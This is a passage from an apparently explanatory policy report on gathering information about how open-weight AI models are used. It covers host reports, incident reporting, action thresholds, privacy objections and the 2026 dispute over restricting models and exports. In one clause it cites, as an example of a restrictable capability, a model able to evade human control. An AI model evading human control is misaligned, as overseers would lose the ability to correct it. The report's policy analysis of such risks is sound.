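| Downtime per month | 20 minutes | 95 minutes | How often customers lose access |
| Share of requests that let the model use other software | 30% | 45% | How much people let models act for them |
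| Requests declined | 0 | 0 | How much misuse the safeguards stop |
| Accounts closed for misuse | 48 | 90 | How much misuse the host finds |

Several of these figures are more useful together. The health sector's use rose sixfold, from 0.8 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens, while the service became less reliable, so officials might ask hospitals what they do when the service fails. The number of accounts closed nearly doubled, but total use also nearly doubled and the number of customers grew by half, so closures per 1,000 customers rose only from 6 to 7.5.

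The zeros are misleading, since this host declined no requests only because it had no filter. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report misuse may encourage them to detect less of it. A good form would therefore also cover how the host looked for misuse and what share of requests it checked, so that a careful host doesn't look worse than a careless one for finding more misuse.

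Stein and colleagues' list does not include a breakdown by model, so companies that host open-weight models would need to add one. If 30 hosts each reported their figures for the same model, a government could add them up to find the model's total commercial use in the country, which neither the developer nor any single host knows. The government could also see when customers moved from one model to another.

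Application providers could report what people use their products for and share conversations from users who agree to it. Stein and colleagues note that people who know they are sharing aren't a typical sample, and fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer. Privacy-preserving systems like Anthropic's Clio could summarize conversations instead, but only for a company that can process them.

Most of the totals would naturally go to a statistics office. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and that the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary reports are quicker to arrange, but the companies with the most to hide may not take part. Figures on misuse would be more useful to a safety institute whose staff can investigate them.

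No government appears to collect such reports from AI hosts yet. They would leave out people who host models themselves.

### Incident reports from people who adapt models

Someone who adapts an open-weight model may be the first to learn that it has caused harm. Suppose a small company retrains one to answer patients' questions, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. The company hears about it from a patient, but the original developer and other companies that use the same model don't. If the company reported the error and the model version to a regulator and the developer, the others could check their own products.

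Existing laws require few of the people who adapt models to report accidents or misuse. A new reporting duty would recover information about accidents and some misuse, but someone who had removed a model's safeguards to help criminals wouldn't report the results. Honest companies might also keep quiet for fear of being sued.

Aviation offers one way to reduce that fear. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme that gives pilots and others some protection from penalties when they report unintentional mistakes. A similar scheme for AI would help people learn from accidents but be less useful for holding companies to account. Stein and colleagues say governments should be clear about which of these goals a reporting system serves. They also note that reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

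Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by collecting cases that are already public and add more demanding measures later. One possibility is an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm. This would help if a company that had adapted a model didn't report an incident, though the citizen might not know which model was involved.

### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

Collecting more data helps only if governments use it. For each risk, NTIA recommends that officials keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. When an indicator crosses its threshold, officials consider the responses they have already prepared. Some indicators should give early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do.

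The appendix to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* works through an example: the risk that AI lets more people build a dangerous weapon. It uses two indicators, how much training someone would need to build the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The possible responses are:

1. Restrict open weights and access to closed models, for particular classes of model.
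2. Restrict access to particular materials.
3. Control customers' ability to train closed models further on dangerous kinds of data.

The numbers in the grid refer to these responses, and 0 means doing nothing:

| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
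| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose tests show that someone with a master's degree could use a model to build the weapon with materials from a lightly regulated supplier. The government could restrict either models of that kind or the materials. If it already regulated the materials heavily, it would do nothing for now. If a later model let a hobbyist do the same, the grid's only remaining response would be to restrict models. NTIA meant the grid to illustrate how the process might work and left the real thresholds to specialists.

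Testers can estimate how much a model helps, and regulators know how suppliers sell the materials. Neither indicator depends on usage data. NTIA says indicators can also be social, such as how widely people have adopted a system.

A government could write a similar entry for investment fraud, using the hosts' quarterly reports. The indicator might be the number of accounts closed for it per 1,000 customers, and the threshold might be a doubling within six months with no change in how the hosts looked for it. If the threshold was reached, the government could warn the public and ask banks to delay suspicious payments. It would also need fraud surveys as a second indicator, because the reports would miss gangs that moved to self-hosted models.

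Writing down an indicator's threshold in advance would make it harder to keep asking for more evidence. It would also help officials decide which information to collect. They could still argue about whether the indicator had crossed its threshold, or ignore it when it did.

### Objections to collecting more information

Many people tell AI models about their health, their relationships or their employer's secrets, and nearly all of them are doing nothing wrong. Companies can produce most of the figures in a quarterly report without anyone reading conversations. Stein and colleagues consider chat log analysis the most sensitive measure they discuss, and say companies should keep it highly automated and let as few employees as possible see personal data. Identity checks are harder to defend on privacy grounds because they connect a name to an account even when its owner has done nothing suspicious.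 Governments could limit these checks to large customers or to the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with hacking.

New duties would be more expensive for small hosts than for Amazon or Google. A government could exempt companies below a certain size, just as the EU applies the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act only to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Criminals might then choose exempt hosts. It would be better to ask small hosts for a short report drawn from their billing records, and to require content checks only of larger ones.

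Some users would move to hosts in countries without these rules. This would hurt efforts to catch criminals more than it would hurt statistics, because most lawful customers have little reason to leave a convenient service, and running the largest models on private hardware is expensive. But a criminal needs only one host that doesn't check identities, so identity checks would work much better if several countries adopted them together.

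Hosts may also fear that figures on their customers' industries and locations would show competitors where to find business. A statistics office can address most of this concern by publishing only combined totals. But Stein and colleagues note that conflicts between commercial interests and public safety can arise when regulators promise full confidentiality, as some have for monitoring products already on sale. Attackers could also learn from details of misuse, so governments would need to limit who receives those details.

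Governments could misuse the data. A government that wanted to suppress protests, for example, could use a list of everyone who had asked a model about them. To limit officials' access to names, statistical reports should contain only totals, and requests for individual records should go through a court. American law already bars statistical agencies from using confidential survey answers for purposes such as law enforcement. These protections depend on independent courts, and in countries without such courts, the risk of misuse is probably reason enough to reject identity checks.

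### The dispute over restricting open weights

Some officials and researchers doubt that better monitoring is enough, and want to keep the most dangerous models from being published or widely used. The UK AI Security Institute says that withholding the weights of a high-risk model can be a strong defence against many of its risks, but it also calls open-weight models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Much of the 2026 dispute is about how to weigh those risks against the benefits of openness, and whether restrictions in one country would work.

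In the United States, the argument has mostly been about Chinese models. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises that report, lists limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings as options. In 2025, the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

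Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that restrictions could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over allegations that they had copied American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of purchasing bans, technical measures against copying and support for American models instead.

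NTIA argued in 2024 that banning the public release of model weights would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they needed to judge the risk. This argument is weaker for a model so dangerous that the first evidence of harm might be a disaster. Supporters of restrictions also make a good point that proof of harm may come only after the weights are public.

Export controls show how difficult it is to restrict even closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to two of its models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight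 models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, for example before a model is published.

American restrictions on model weights also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way. NTIA expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, than to one based on what it expresses.

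The effect of restricting a model depends largely on who else can supply a similar one. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing strong models, criminals could still download Chinese ones, which already lead in downloads. An American restriction would achieve more if only American developers could build such models, or if China agreed to a similar rule.

A ban on using Chinese models could also leave governments with less information. American hosts would stop offering the models, and people who still wanted them would use foreign hosts or run them at home. The United States would lose the American hosts' billing records and any chance of getting quarterly reports from them. Requiring developers to host a model for a period before publishing it would create records that wouldn't otherwise exist. But the United States couldn't easily impose this requirement on a Chinese developer,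 and the developer would hold the records.

### How the options compare

A government could combine several of these methods, since each covers a different part of a model's use:

| Method | Who collects the information, and who receives it | What it restores | What it leaves unseen | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting before publication | Developer; a government if the developer shares it | An early view of real use | Everything people do with the weights afterwards | Briefly, with Kimi K3 |
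| Verified access | Developer; US government involved in some reviews | Users' identities and purposes; some records from other companies' clouds | People who use other models | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI for security work |
| Identity checks and content scans | Host or cloud company; police on request | Customers' names; suspicious requests if the host scans for them | Private hardware, hosts abroad, false identities | Little beyond payment details at many hosts of open-weight models |
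| Library records | Library and publisher; a safety institute could get totals | Who first downloaded a model and how it spread | Later copies and all use | Yes, where publishers require a login |
| Provenance and watermarks | Libraries and investigators; police or researchers | Which model a copy or text came from | Unpublished models, lost watermarks, users' identities | Mostly in research |
| Quarterly reports | Hosts; statistics office or safety institute | Total use by model, sector and region | Private hardware and misuse that hosts don't look for | Apparently not |
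| Incident reports from adapters | Companies that adapt models; regulator and developer | Accidents and the models involved | Deliberate misuse and harm nobody notices | Rarely required |
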